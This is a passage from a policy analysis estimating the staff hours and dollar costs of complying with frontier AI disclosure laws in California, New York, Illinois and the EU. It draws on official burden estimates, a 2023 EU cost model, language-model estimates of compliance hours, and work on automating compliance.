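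This procedure applies to agency regulations, not statutes, and SB 53 puts its main duties in the statute itself. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, and a definition covering many more companies might have cost enough to require an assessment. The final law gives no agency that power. Any regulation that accepts a federal incident-reporting standard would be meant to remove duplicate work.

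The $50 million threshold would also be hard to reach for a rule that applied only to frontier developers. If the rule covered ten companies, it would have to cost them an average of $5 million each a year. A rule that cost each company $4 million a year would require only a simpler economic analysis from a California agency, although a company might reasonably consider that cost a heavy burden.

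New York is more likely to produce an estimate, because its new office can write rules. The State Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency that proposes a rule to publish a regulatory impact statement, which includes the expected cost to the companies that must comply. If the office proposed additional reporting duties, its statement would cover only the cost of the new rule, not the cost of the duties the RAISE Act already imposes.

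For federal bills, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to review each bill that a congressional committee approves and reports to the full House or Senate. CBO must identify any mandates the bill would impose on private companies and determine whether their total direct cost would exceed a threshold in any of the first five years. Congress set the threshold at $100 million in 1996, and inflation has since raised it to about $200 million. CBO must estimate the cost if it would exceed the threshold; otherwise, it only has to state that the cost would not and briefly explain why.

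This requirement would apply to the FRONTIER Act if a committee reported it, but it does not apply to a discussion draft such as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. CBO would also consider any mandate on the states separately, and it generally treats a ban on enforcing state laws as such a mandate.

The 1995 law defines direct cost in almost the same way as incremental cost. CBO must exclude what companies would spend to comply with federal, state and local laws already in effect, and what they already spend on the same activity as part of their business. The second exclusion should cover voluntary safety work and, presumably, work done to meet European Union requirements. CBO must also subtract direct savings from the same bill, which could include savings on filings and fees that developers no longer owe if Congress preempts the state laws.

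Suppose, in another invented case, that a federal disclosure law required each of ten developers to do $3 million of work a year, of which they already did $2.5 million because of state laws and existing practice. The direct cost would be $500,000 each, or $5 million in total. If preemption saved each company $400,000 in state fees and filings, the total would fall to $1 million. An opponent could still accurately describe the bill as imposing $30 million a year in duties.

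The Illinois audit would be difficult to classify because it does not begin until January 2028. If Congress enacted a federal audit requirement in 2027, CBO would have to decide whether the Illinois duty was already "in effect". If it was, CBO would count little added cost for a company that operates in Illinois; if not, it would count the whole audit as a federal cost. At a hypothetical $1 million per audit, that decision would change the total for ten developers by $10 million a year.

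Even then, the total would be far below the $200 million threshold, so CBO might not publish a dollar figure. If the bill covered ten companies, a finding that its cost was below the threshold would mean only that they would spend less than about $20 million a year each, on average.

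## Official estimates of reporting hours

CBO may never publish a dollar figure for a federal disclosure bill, but the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to estimate the time needed to complete most federal forms, called burden hours, however small the total cost. The closest precedent for frontier AI is a 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have required developers to report on their models every quarter. California published detailed hour estimates for new privacy rules the same year, though those rules apply mainly to ordinary businesses.

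### How agencies calculate burden hours

GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the standard calculation:

burden hours per year = respondents × reports per year × hours per report

cost of time = burden hours × hourly wage

If ten developers each filed four reports a year and each report took 50 hours, they would spend 2,000 hours a year in total. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, their time would cost $200,000. The agency then adds any spending on equipment or record storage.

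Federal guidance tells agencies to leave out work that is already customary in an industry, so burden hours approximate incremental cost. But agencies decide what is customary, and they are not always consistent. Transportation officials told GAO that they had assigned no dollar cost to some tasks because companies do them anyway, yet the department had counted the hours for those tasks.

The Act binds only federal agencies, so no state had to make such an estimate for its frontier law. It also exempts questions put to fewer than ten people or companies, so an agency could question two or three developers without an estimate. A regulation of general application counts as reaching at least ten, so a federal rule on frontier reports would need an estimate even though the industry may have fewer than ten large developers.

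### The Commerce Department proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed its reporting rule on September 11, 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. According to the Federal Register (2024), the rule would have applied to any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to start within six months. California later adopted the same computing threshold, but the BIS proposal had no revenue test. It also covered the owners of very large computing clusters, so a cloud provider that trained no models of its own might have had to report.

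Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a notice of its training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The company would have had 14 days to correct any answers BIS found incomplete and seven days to answer any further request for clarification. A company whose activity stopped would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

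The questions would have covered current and planned training, the ownership and security of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. BIS could also have asked about other risks to safety or national security. Much of this overlaps with what SB 53 now requires in frameworks and transparency reports. But BIS would have kept the answers confidential, so companies would not have had to prepare a public version.

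BIS estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents, and put the number of companies at between zero and 15. It published no wage, dollar cost or breakdown by task. It planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for surveys of defense-related industries, and judged that the extra hours did not require revising that approval's estimates.

If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about 83 a quarter, which is roughly two weeks of work for one person. Trade associations calculated this per-company figure; BIS did not publish one. If the total is correct, 333 hours is the minimum per company, because fewer companies would each spend more (500 hours for ten companies and 1,000 for five). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described it as the maximum that BIS expected. BIS probably based its total on about 15 companies,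 in which case 333 hours is the fairest reading of what it expected from each.

The estimate covers only the time spent on reporting. BIS wanted the results of any red-team tests a company had run and did not require new ones. Eighty-three hours might be enough to assemble answers from finished tests, but it is certainly too little time to run them.

California's quarterly summary covers only the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so it should take less time than a BIS report would have. But the BIS figure does not include time for writing a framework, preparing for incidents or undergoing an audit.

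### Objections from industry

Trade associations disputed the estimate in comments dated October 11, 2024, the filing deadline. CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), citing its members' experience, said quarterly reporting would be "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". The U.S. Chamber surveyed its members and reached the same view.

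CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber offered no figures of their own, although some companies had already done similar reporting. In January 2024, BIS had sent a mandatory survey on the same subjects to companies it believed were developing such models. Those companies could have told BIS confidentially how long the survey took, though they may not have kept track. Without a figure, BIS could not tell whether the associations thought the correct estimate was 500 hours or 5,000.

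The Chamber said reporting would take time from five groups: computing infrastructure staff, model builders, evaluators and red-teamers, business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support each group. An even split of 83 hours would give each group about 17 hours a quarter to gather information, draft answers and have them approved. That seems tight for technical questions about unreleased models, so the Chamber's complaint is plausible even though it gave no figure.

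The only estimate in dollars came from Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X. Rinehart reports that Wan expected the rule to cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, that would be about 2,900 to 4,100 hours, or roughly nine to twelve times the official figure. Rinehart does not explain how Wan calculated this range, and a payments company has no obvious experience of reporting on frontier models, so the estimate deserves little weight. Rinehart also obtained estimates of hours from language models, but these varied widely.

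The associations mostly wanted fewer reports. CCIA and SIIA asked for one or two a year, and the Chamber asked for one. In the standard formula, going from four reports to one cuts the hours by 75 percent, but the real saving would be smaller because a yearly report has to cover all four quarters. A company would mainly save the repeated work of coordinating teams and getting approval. SIIA also asked BIS to align its questions with foreign rules, including the EU's Code of Practice, which was then being drafted. For a company that reports to several governments, aligned questions might save more time than reporting less often.

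Two groups that supported the rule proposed changes to its reporting requirements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (MIRI, 2024) suggested matching the schedule to the typical length of a large training run and adding separate reports for unexpected developments. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports. Either change could have made the 5,000-hour estimate obsolete before the rule took effect.

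The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025. No company filed a quarterly report, so there are no actual hours to compare with the estimate.

### California's privacy rules

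California's privacy rules require certain businesses to assess the risks of using personal data, audit their cybersecurity and give consumers some control over automated decisions. The state privacy agency's economic assessment of the draft rules (CPPA, 2024) gives much more detail than BIS did. It counts only work beyond what existing law requires, termed the "regulatory delta".

After consulting people in industry, the CPPA's economists estimated that a firm's first risk assessment would take 120 hours. A complete assessment usually occupies several employees for months, but the 120 hours cover only organizing and recording information that, in the economists' view, other laws already required firms to collect. The economists valued each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the rates for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), for a total of $6,768 per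 firm. They expected later years to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, equivalent to 18 to 36 hours.

The average weights office staff and lawyers equally and excludes executives, although the economists expected executives to take part. If lawyers did all the work, the same 120 hours would cost about $12,100. Rinehart calculates that outside consultants at $148 an hour would charge $17,760.

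The agency's estimates for cybersecurity audits are more relevant to large AI companies because they vary with a firm's revenue.

| Official estimate | Hours per company | Hourly rate | First-year cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS quarterly reports | 333, if 15 companies report | Not given | Not given |
| CPPA risk assessment | 120 | $56.40 | $6,768 |
| CPPA security audit, revenue under $100 million | 750 | $75 | $56,250 |
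| CPPA security audit, revenue of $100 million to $1 billion | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |
| CPPA security audit, revenue above $1 billion | 1,250 | $290 | $362,500 |

An audit of the largest firms takes two-thirds more hours than an audit of the smallest, but it costs more than six times as much. Most of the difference comes from the hourly rate, because the economists expected big companies to hire the most established auditors and small ones to use their own staff. They also assumed that half of the largest firms already assessed their security under a recognized framework, which would cut the cost by 30 percent, to $253,750. They had no data on the size of this saving, so they also tested savings of 10 and 50 percent, which would put the cost at $326,250 or $181,250.

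### Why ordinary businesses are a poor model

CPPA's economists estimated that between 13,082 and 52,326 businesses would need a risk assessment. Their estimate of the total first-year cost ranged from $89 million to $354 million, entirely because the number of businesses was uncertain. For the frontier laws, the hours per company are more uncertain than the number of companies. An average of 120 hours can produce a sound total for 50,000 businesses even if few of them spend exactly 120, but with five to ten developers, one company that has to build its procedures from scratch could change the industry total substantially.

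Office staff and compliance officers can organize much of the information in a retailer's privacy assessment, but an AI developer needs researchers to explain what a red-team test found and whether a safeguard works. Those researchers earn far more than $56.40 an hour, and reporting takes them away from other technical work.

The assumption that costs fall to 15 to 30 percent after the first year is reasonable for a business that uses personal data in much the same way every year. A frontier developer releases new models with new capabilities, so it has to reach new conclusions even when it reuses its template. CPPA's economists also expected new compliance services to appear and lower the price of security audits. Thousands of businesses are a large enough market to attract such services, but ten AI developers may be too few.

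The estimate is probably too high for companies that already comply with similar laws elsewhere. The economists acknowledged that the privacy laws of the EU and Colorado require similar risk assessments, which would reduce the extra work of complying in California. But they could not reliably measure the saving, so they assigned every firm the full 120 hours. The same method applied to New York's frontier law would produce the same estimate whether or not a developer already complied with California's.

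The official cost figures for the risk assessments California requires add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years. They are $207 million for the first year and between $31 million and $62 million for each of the next nine. Rinehart uses these figures but misstates the ten-year cost as $4 billion to $7 billion in present value.

In May 2025, the agency narrowed the rules, which it expected to save businesses about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, in the first year (Privacy World, *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business*, 2025). The ten-year estimate for all the rules fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations*, 2025). The estimates fell because the rules changed, so the reductions do not show that the original forecast was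 wrong. Businesses had to begin complying with the risk-assessment rules by January 2026, but they need not send the agency any information about their assessments until April 2028 (Alston & Bird, 2025). It is therefore too early to judge the 120-hour estimate.

The European Commission's 2021 cost study did not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, because legislators added them to the AI Act later. When the Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws in November 2025, it forecast savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. But that package also covered data protection, cookies and cybersecurity reports, so the total cannot be converted into a cost per AI provider.

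### How accurate official forecasts have been

GAO's 2018 review examined 200 federal information collections, the 50 with the most burden hours at each of four agencies. Seventy-six had no dollar estimate for respondents' time, the same omission that BIS made in 2024. GAO also found large arithmetic mistakes in both directions. The Department of Agriculture understated the record-keeping costs of a food-labeling rule by as much as $270 million and overstated the same rule's hours by 171,444. The Department of Health and Human Services overstated the burden of one health-coverage collection by about 12.8 million hours. The Department of Transportation left 30 seconds out of a vehicle-inspection task and so understated its total by about 450,000 hours.

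These mistakes are weak evidence about the BIS estimate, because GAO found them mostly by checking the agencies' arithmetic, not by comparing forecasts with the time people actually spent. Thirty seconds per task adds up to 450,000 hours only when people repeat the task tens of millions of times, whereas a frontier rule would involve perhaps 40 reports a year. The main risk in estimating hours for such a rule is misjudging how long one report takes.

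Another common error was leaving out benefits such as insurance and paid leave, which made costs look too low. This affected 84 of the 119 estimates for collections in which employees might fill in the forms for their employers. Including benefits at 33 percent of wages would have raised one estimate for the federal food-assistance program from $356 million to $474 million. CPPA's $56.40 average wage also excludes benefits.

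Agencies seldom learn how long their forms take to complete. Of the four that GAO examined, only the Internal Revenue Service reported surveying the people who complete its forms, and only for its two largest collections. The others relied on existing data and professional judgment. Agencies recorded consulting the public beyond the required notices for 113 of the 200 collections, but they mentioned the hour estimates in only six of those records. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argues that public comment under the Act is rarely effective and causes long delays, although it credits White House reviews with some very large cuts in unnecessary paperwork.

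Comments can improve an estimate when they identify a missing step. The Food and Drug Administration had estimated that a pharmacist would take five seconds to give a patient a printed medication guide. A distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first, and the agency raised its estimate to three minutes. The Chamber's list of the teams that would have to contribute is the nearest equivalent in the BIS case.

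The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows a more direct comparison between forecast and later costs. It requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls every year, and many must also have an auditor check them. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forecast that this would cost companies an average of $91,000 a year each, excluding the auditor's fee. A 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, found that the first year cost an average of $4.36 million. About $1.3 million of that went to the auditor, and the rest was more than 30 times the SEC's forecast.

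This comparison exaggerates the SEC's error because the surveyed companies had average revenue of about $5 billion, while the SEC's average included thousands of much smaller firms. However, large frontier developers are closer in size to the surveyed companies. Costs also fell more slowly than the CPPA's economists assume for privacy work. The same association found an average cost of $2.9 million for 2006, about two-thirds of the first-year figure.

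The SEC made its forecast before a new oversight board had written the detailed standard for auditors. That standard, issued in 2004, led to extensive testing, and the board replaced it with a less demanding one in 2007. Illinois has likewise specified what its AI audits must cover but not how much testing is enough. Until auditors and state officials settle that, an estimate of the audit's hours could be far too low, even if the estimates for routine filings are about right.

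## Cost models built from staff time and wages

No agency appears to have estimated how many hours SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice takes from a developer's staff. Two outside estimates come closest. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, estimates that complying with a strict draft of the AI Act would cost about $1.5 million for one very large model. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used language models to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with a version of the RAISE Act. At a lawyer's wage, those hours would cost between $108,000 and $283,000 in the first year. Legislators rewrote both texts before they became law, so neither estimate is for a rule in force.

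### A 2023 model of a stricter EU draft

In December 2023, before the final round of EU negotiations on the AI Act, The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b in the European Parliament's June 2023 draft. It chose that text because it was the most demanding under negotiation. Article 28b would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them with help from independent experts, write extensive technical documentation and run a quality management system.

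The Future Society tried to count only the work the draft would add to existing practice. The table gives its results for a model trained with 10^24 operations and one trained with 10^26, the threshold the American states later adopted.

| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
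| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment needed to build the model | €60.7 million | €1.99 billion |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, the group assumed five extra employees on top of the red-teamers a developer already had. Three would work on operations and legal matters for €200,000 a year each. The other two would be researchers paid €424,906, the highest salary the group found in a job advertisement, for a job on Anthropic's red team. They would need three months for the smaller model and a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power, or 5.33 months at 10^26.

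The Future Society assumed that external evaluators would charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for three months on the largest models. The developer would assign the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them and pay €30,000 in fixed fees. One evaluation would cost about €216,000. The Future Society also assumed that nine in ten of the largest models would fail the first evaluation and pass a second, so it multiplied the cost by 1.9. The €360,000 for paperwork comes mostly from the European Commission's 2021 figure for a quality management system in high-risk AI and is the same for models of every size.

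Several of these choices raise the total. San Francisco salaries are two to three times those in Europe, according to the group, and a 90 percent failure rate is pessimistic. Pay may have risen since 2023, but doubling every salary would bring the total to only €2.25 million, or 0.11 percent of the investment.

The number of releases matters more. A developer that released four models a year would incur the evaluation costs four times, for a total of about €4.6 million a year if it pays for documentation once. It would also need more than one evaluation team, because four evaluations of 5.33 months each do not fit into twelve months.

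The Future Society called its result an "upper bound", which is doubtful because its cost model has no entry for several of Article 28b's requirements. Developers also had to check their training data for bias, measure energy use, register each model and publish a summary of copyrighted training data.

The 0.07 percent depends even more on the group's denominator of €1.99 billion. Most of that is the price of buying an entire cluster of chips and networking equipment, charged in full to one model even though the cluster can later train or run others. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler put the computing cost of one 10^26 training run at about $70 million, excluding staff and any computation after the main run. The same compliance cost is 2.2 percent of that figure.

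Frontier training costs have also changed greatly from one generation to the next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists $41 million for GPT-4's training run and quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a later generation would cost about $10 billion. Compliance would cost 0.015 percent of that amount. The euro total is more useful than the percentage because it does not change with the price of chips.

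Only part of that total has a counterpart in the state laws. California and New York require no external evaluation, and no state law makes a release depend on passing one. The states also let developers choose their own tests. If a state law added only the documentation and quality management, the cost would be €360,000, a quarter of the total. The EU's Code is closer to Article 28b, but it has its own list of duties.

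The Future Society recommended stricter binding requirements than those under negotiation and was confident that they would not hinder innovation. Its salary and retest assumptions weakened the case for that position, but its choice of denominator strengthened it. The finding that compliance costs little compared with a €2 billion cluster is sound, but the recommendation covered models from 10^24 operations upward, and at the lower end of that range compliance takes a share nineteen times larger.

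### Rinehart's language-model estimates

In March 2025, Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours compliance would take in the first year and in each later year. That June, using what he called a similar method, he asked leading models to read the RAISE Act and give the same two estimates for a frontier model company. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after. Rinehart equated the first-year work with one full-time employee. At 2,080 hours a year per employee, the first-year range is equivalent to about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees.

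The highest first-year answer is 2.6 times the lowest, and the highest answer for later years is 5.7 times the lowest. The March results also varied. For the Commerce Department's quarterly reports, Rinehart got estimates of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude, against an official figure of 333 hours per company. He concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", although ChatGPT's answer was below the official one. By June he was instead describing the models' figures from the same exercise as often similar to the official ones but higher for later years.

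Nobody has compared these answers with the records of a real company. Rinehart took the idea from an experiment by Park and colleagues (2024), who simulated 1,052 real people from interviews and then measured how closely the simulations reproduced those people's attitudes. Rinehart's imaginary compliance officers were not based on interviews, and he had no real answers to compare with theirs. Agreement among models would prove little, since they are trained on much of the same text, possibly including official estimates. Rinehart fairly described the March estimates as "heroic" and as a gut check.

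The estimate also depends on what he asked the models. He asked for the hours needed to comply, and his account does not mention telling them what a developer already did. Assemblymember Bores, the bill's author, had said that most companies would need to change little. An estimate that ignores existing work cannot test that claim, because it counts a safety framework the company published years ago as new work.

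The bill was also stricter than the law that takes effect in January. Rinehart listed regular third-party audits and detailed test records kept for five years among the bill's requirements. The legislature had apparently dropped the audits by the time it passed the bill that month, since Zvi Mowshowitz's provision-by-provision review of the passed text, *RTFB*, mentions none. Governor Hochul objected that the passed bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the 2026 amendment changed it again. The final Act also has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk.

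A publicly shared Claude conversation, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, may be one of Rinehart's runs. Its subtitle refers to a compliance officer at a "Frontier Model Company", which matches his method and wording. Its upper estimates of 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,600 for later years are almost identical to his. But it names no author, and it lists maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, whereas Rinehart described fines of 5 to 15 percent of computing costs, so the two did not use the same draft. Because the link to Rinehart is likely but unproven, the breakdown below is best treated as an example of what such an estimate contains.

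| Duty in the bill Claude read | First-year hours | Hours in later years | In New York's final law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 | Yes, as the frontier AI framework |
| Test records | 200–300 | 100–150 | In part |
| Publishing and sending documents | 150–200 | 60–80 | Yes, with changes |
| Yearly independent audit | 300–400 | 200–280 | No |
| Incident reporting | 100–150 | 50–80 | Yes, with a narrower definition |
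| Whistleblower protection | 200–250 | 60–80 | No |
| Legal and compliance systems | 400–500 | 200–250 | In part |
| Duties before training, for new entrants | 150–200 | 50–75 | Not for an established developer |
| Sum of the items | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 | |
| Total that Claude gave | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 | |

Claude's totals do not match the sums of its own items. The first-year total is 200 hours too high at both ends of the range, and the total for later years is 400 to 485 hours too high. If this run produced the top of Rinehart's range for later years, that figure should have been 1,115 hours, not 1,600.

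Removing the audit, the whistleblower duties and the duties for new entrants cuts the first-year items by about a third, to between 1,250 and 1,750 hours. But the final law also requires work that the draft did not, including a report on each new model, quarterly summaries of internal risk and the ownership statement. Rinehart's range could be too high or too low for the present law, even for a developer that has no compliance work in place.

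### What the hours cost

The next table prices Rinehart's range at two hourly rates: $100.61, the lawyer's wage from California's privacy assessment, and $500, a hypothetical fee for outside counsel. The last column compares the higher cost with the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

| Rinehart's estimate | Hours | At $100.61 | At $500 | Higher cost as a share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
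| First year, low | 1,070 | $108,000 | $535,000 | 0.11% |
| First year, high | 2,810 | $283,000 | $1,405,000 | 0.28% |
| Each later year, low | 280 | $28,000 | $140,000 | 0.03% |
| Each later year, high | 1,600 | $161,000 | $800,000 | 0.16% |

At the lawyer's wage, even the highest first-year estimate is less than 0.06 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold. The Future Society's total, about $1.5 million at the exchange rate it used, is 0.3 percent. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the same costs would be one-hundredth as large a share of revenue.

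Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated that American firms spend an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bill on regulatory work. If a developer just above the revenue threshold had 1,000 employees, Rinehart's highest first-year figure would be 0.14 percent of their working hours, about a tenth of that average. The comparison is rough, because the developer's lawyers and researchers may earn more than its average employee, and the frontier laws are only some of the rules it must follow.

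The Future Society's total is higher partly because it assumes higher salaries, which average about €139 an hour, but mostly because it includes more work. Its two evaluation teams would spend roughly 6,100 staff hours on one 10^26 model, more than twice Rinehart's highest figure for a whole year. The Future Society's estimate covers additional tests, while the Claude breakdown consists largely of writing, legal review and administration, with 200 to 300 hours for developing technical protocols. A law that requires developers to describe their tests should cost closer to Rinehart's figure, and one that requires them to run more tests could easily cost more than The Future Society's estimate.

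### Estimating the second and third laws

Neither model covers several laws at once, and no newer model appears to estimate the cost of complying with SB 53 or the EU's Code. In January 2026, Marino and Lane were still citing older figures, including one of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system under the AI Act. The nearest recent work is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which pairs each safety measure in a draft of the Code with excerpts from more than a dozen companies' public documents. It could help measure how much work developers can reuse, but it does not estimate staff hours.

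A rough estimate for New York and Illinois can combine Rinehart's hours with the duty-by-duty comparison of the laws. A developer that already complies with California can reuse its work for three of New York's six duties, must adapt it for one and must start afresh on two. In Illinois, after California and New York, it reuses work for three of eight duties, adapts it for three and starts afresh on two. The hours that each law adds are then:

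H × (share reused × r + share adapted × a + share new)

H is the time the developer would need to comply with the law if no other law applied. The developer still spends a fraction r of a duty's normal time when it can reuse existing work, and a fraction a when it has to adapt that work.

The first version of the estimate uses these assumptions:

- H is 1,940 hours for each law, the midpoint of Rinehart's first-year range.
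- Every duty in a law takes the same amount of time.
- A reused duty takes 5 percent of its normal time and an adapted one 30 percent. Both percentages are guesses.
- The developer complies with California first, then New York, then Illinois, and all of Illinois's duties are in force, as they will be from 2028.

New York then adds 41 percent of H, or 792 hours, and Illinois adds 38 percent, or 740 hours. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

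| Assumption changed | New York adds | Illinois adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 792 hours | 740 hours |
| H is 1,070 hours | 437 | 408 |
| H is 2,810 hours | 1,147 | 1,071 |
| Reused duties take no time | 744 | 703 |
| Reused duties take 15 percent | 889 | 812 |
| Adapted duties take 10 percent | 728 | 594 |
| Adapted duties take 60 percent | 889 | 958 |
| Each duty has its own hours | 108 | 530 |

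The last change moves New York's result most, by 684 hours. Equal weights treat two small tasks, filing an ownership statement and paying a fee, as a third of the law. Illinois's result is less sensitive to the weights because one of its new duties, the audit, is large, and it depends more on H.

In that last row, the hours for the framework, incident reporting, the whistleblower process and the audit are midpoints from the Claude breakdown. The hours for the other four duties are assumptions.

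| Duty | Hours from a standing start | New York adds | Illinois adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Reports on new models | 200 | 10 | 60 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Incident reporting | 125 | 38 | 6 |
| Whistleblower process | 225 | No duty | 68 |
| Ownership statement | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Independent audit, staff time only | 350 | No duty | 350 |
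| Paying the fee, staff time only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 108 | 530 |

This version is more believable because it doesn't treat a form as equal to a safety framework. New York's 108 hours would cost about $11,000 at the lawyer's wage or $54,000 at $500 an hour. Either sum is probably less than the state's yearly assessment. Illinois's 530 hours would cost $53,000 or $265,000 at those rates, excluding the auditor's bill. The audit accounts for two-thirds of the Illinois hours and will continue to, since Claude estimated that it would require 200 to 280 hours of recurring work a year.

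Lawyers may spend longer on reused documents than this estimate allows. Wiley's lawyers wrote in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the Act sets "another unique state standard", and a cautious company might have counsel check every California document against New York's text. If duties met with reused documents took 15 percent of their normal time, New York would add 198 hours. Companies could also be more cautious because New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17 to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

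The 20-hour estimate for an ownership statement will soon be tested. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A listed company might finish in a day, but a private laboratory with dozens of investors to trace could take much longer than 20 hours. The hours for incident reporting cover only preparation, since a report itself should take little time. Zvi argued that a report under the 2025 bill could be two sentences long.

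The same method is less suitable for the EU. No duties are reused, two are adapted and two are new, so equal weights give 65 percent of H, or about 1,260 hours. That is probably too low, since The Future Society allowed several times as many hours to evaluate one model under the stricter draft.

### How much of the work AI can do

All these estimates assume that people do the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will do a growing share of it. They generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation.

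O'Keefe and Frazier's list of tasks suitable for AI agents covers much of what frontier disclosure laws require. Agents could test models for dangerous behavior, compile and file transparency reports, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. But people must still guard data centers, some tests depend on human testers trying to misuse a model, and agents cannot shorten waiting periods set by law. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect more of the cost to remain than Paul Ohm does. Ohm, a law professor, has predicted that compliance costs will fall close to zero.

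When a second or third state law repeats existing requirements, the repeated work is the easiest to automate. An AI agent could put a California summary into another state's form, produce the machine-readable version for Illinois and keep a calendar of deadlines. It is harder to delegate deciding whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, or approving a public statement about catastrophic risk, since the company can be fined if the statement is misleading. AI can also help collect evidence for the Illinois audit, but it can't replace the independent auditor.

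*Governance-as-Code* (2026) measured how much time automation saved on a related task. Researchers turned requirements of the EU's AI Act into automatic checks and ran them on a chatbot that people had already audited by hand. The manual audit took 72 hours. The automated version reproduced every finding in 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. The 75 percent saving comes from a single chatbot and applies to duties other than frontier AI disclosure, such as human oversight and the marking of AI-generated content. Experts still used their judgment to set the threshold for passing each check.

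If AI saved 75 percent of the New York hours and of the Illinois hours outside the audit, and half of the staff time for the audit, the two laws would add about 247 hours instead of 638. At the lawyer's wage, that would save $39,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers do not need automation to file four summaries in three states. Marino and Lane argue that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance, because complex systems are outgrowing what human experts can handle, and that may be true of rules that reach into every part of an AI system.

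If AI did half of the internal evaluation work in The Future Society's estimate, the developer would save about €322,000 on each 10^26 model, several times what it would save on the state filings. Frontier developers are well placed to do this because they build the most capable models, and some already use them for red-teaming. But the evaluations also support the developer's safety claims, so someone still has to check that the automated tests find what human testers would.

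O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which some laws would take effect only once tools exist to comply with them. In their example, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify those models. The tool could have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each, and could cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation. Such a trigger caps the cost for every company, whereas a revenue threshold only exempts the companies least able to pay.

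O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that a risky capability arrives before the tool does. They also expect officials to have trouble measuring how much a tool saves. California's law is already in force and the other two states have set start dates for theirs, so a trigger would be more useful in a federal bill that added new testing duties. Waiting would gain little for disclosure alone, because the paperwork is already cheap for the companies covered.

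A developer's own tools cannot reduce New York's assessment. But O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators also automate some of their work, such as analyzing comments and answering companies' questions, and any money this saved New York's office should eventually lower the assessment.

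## What lawyers, consultants and auditors report

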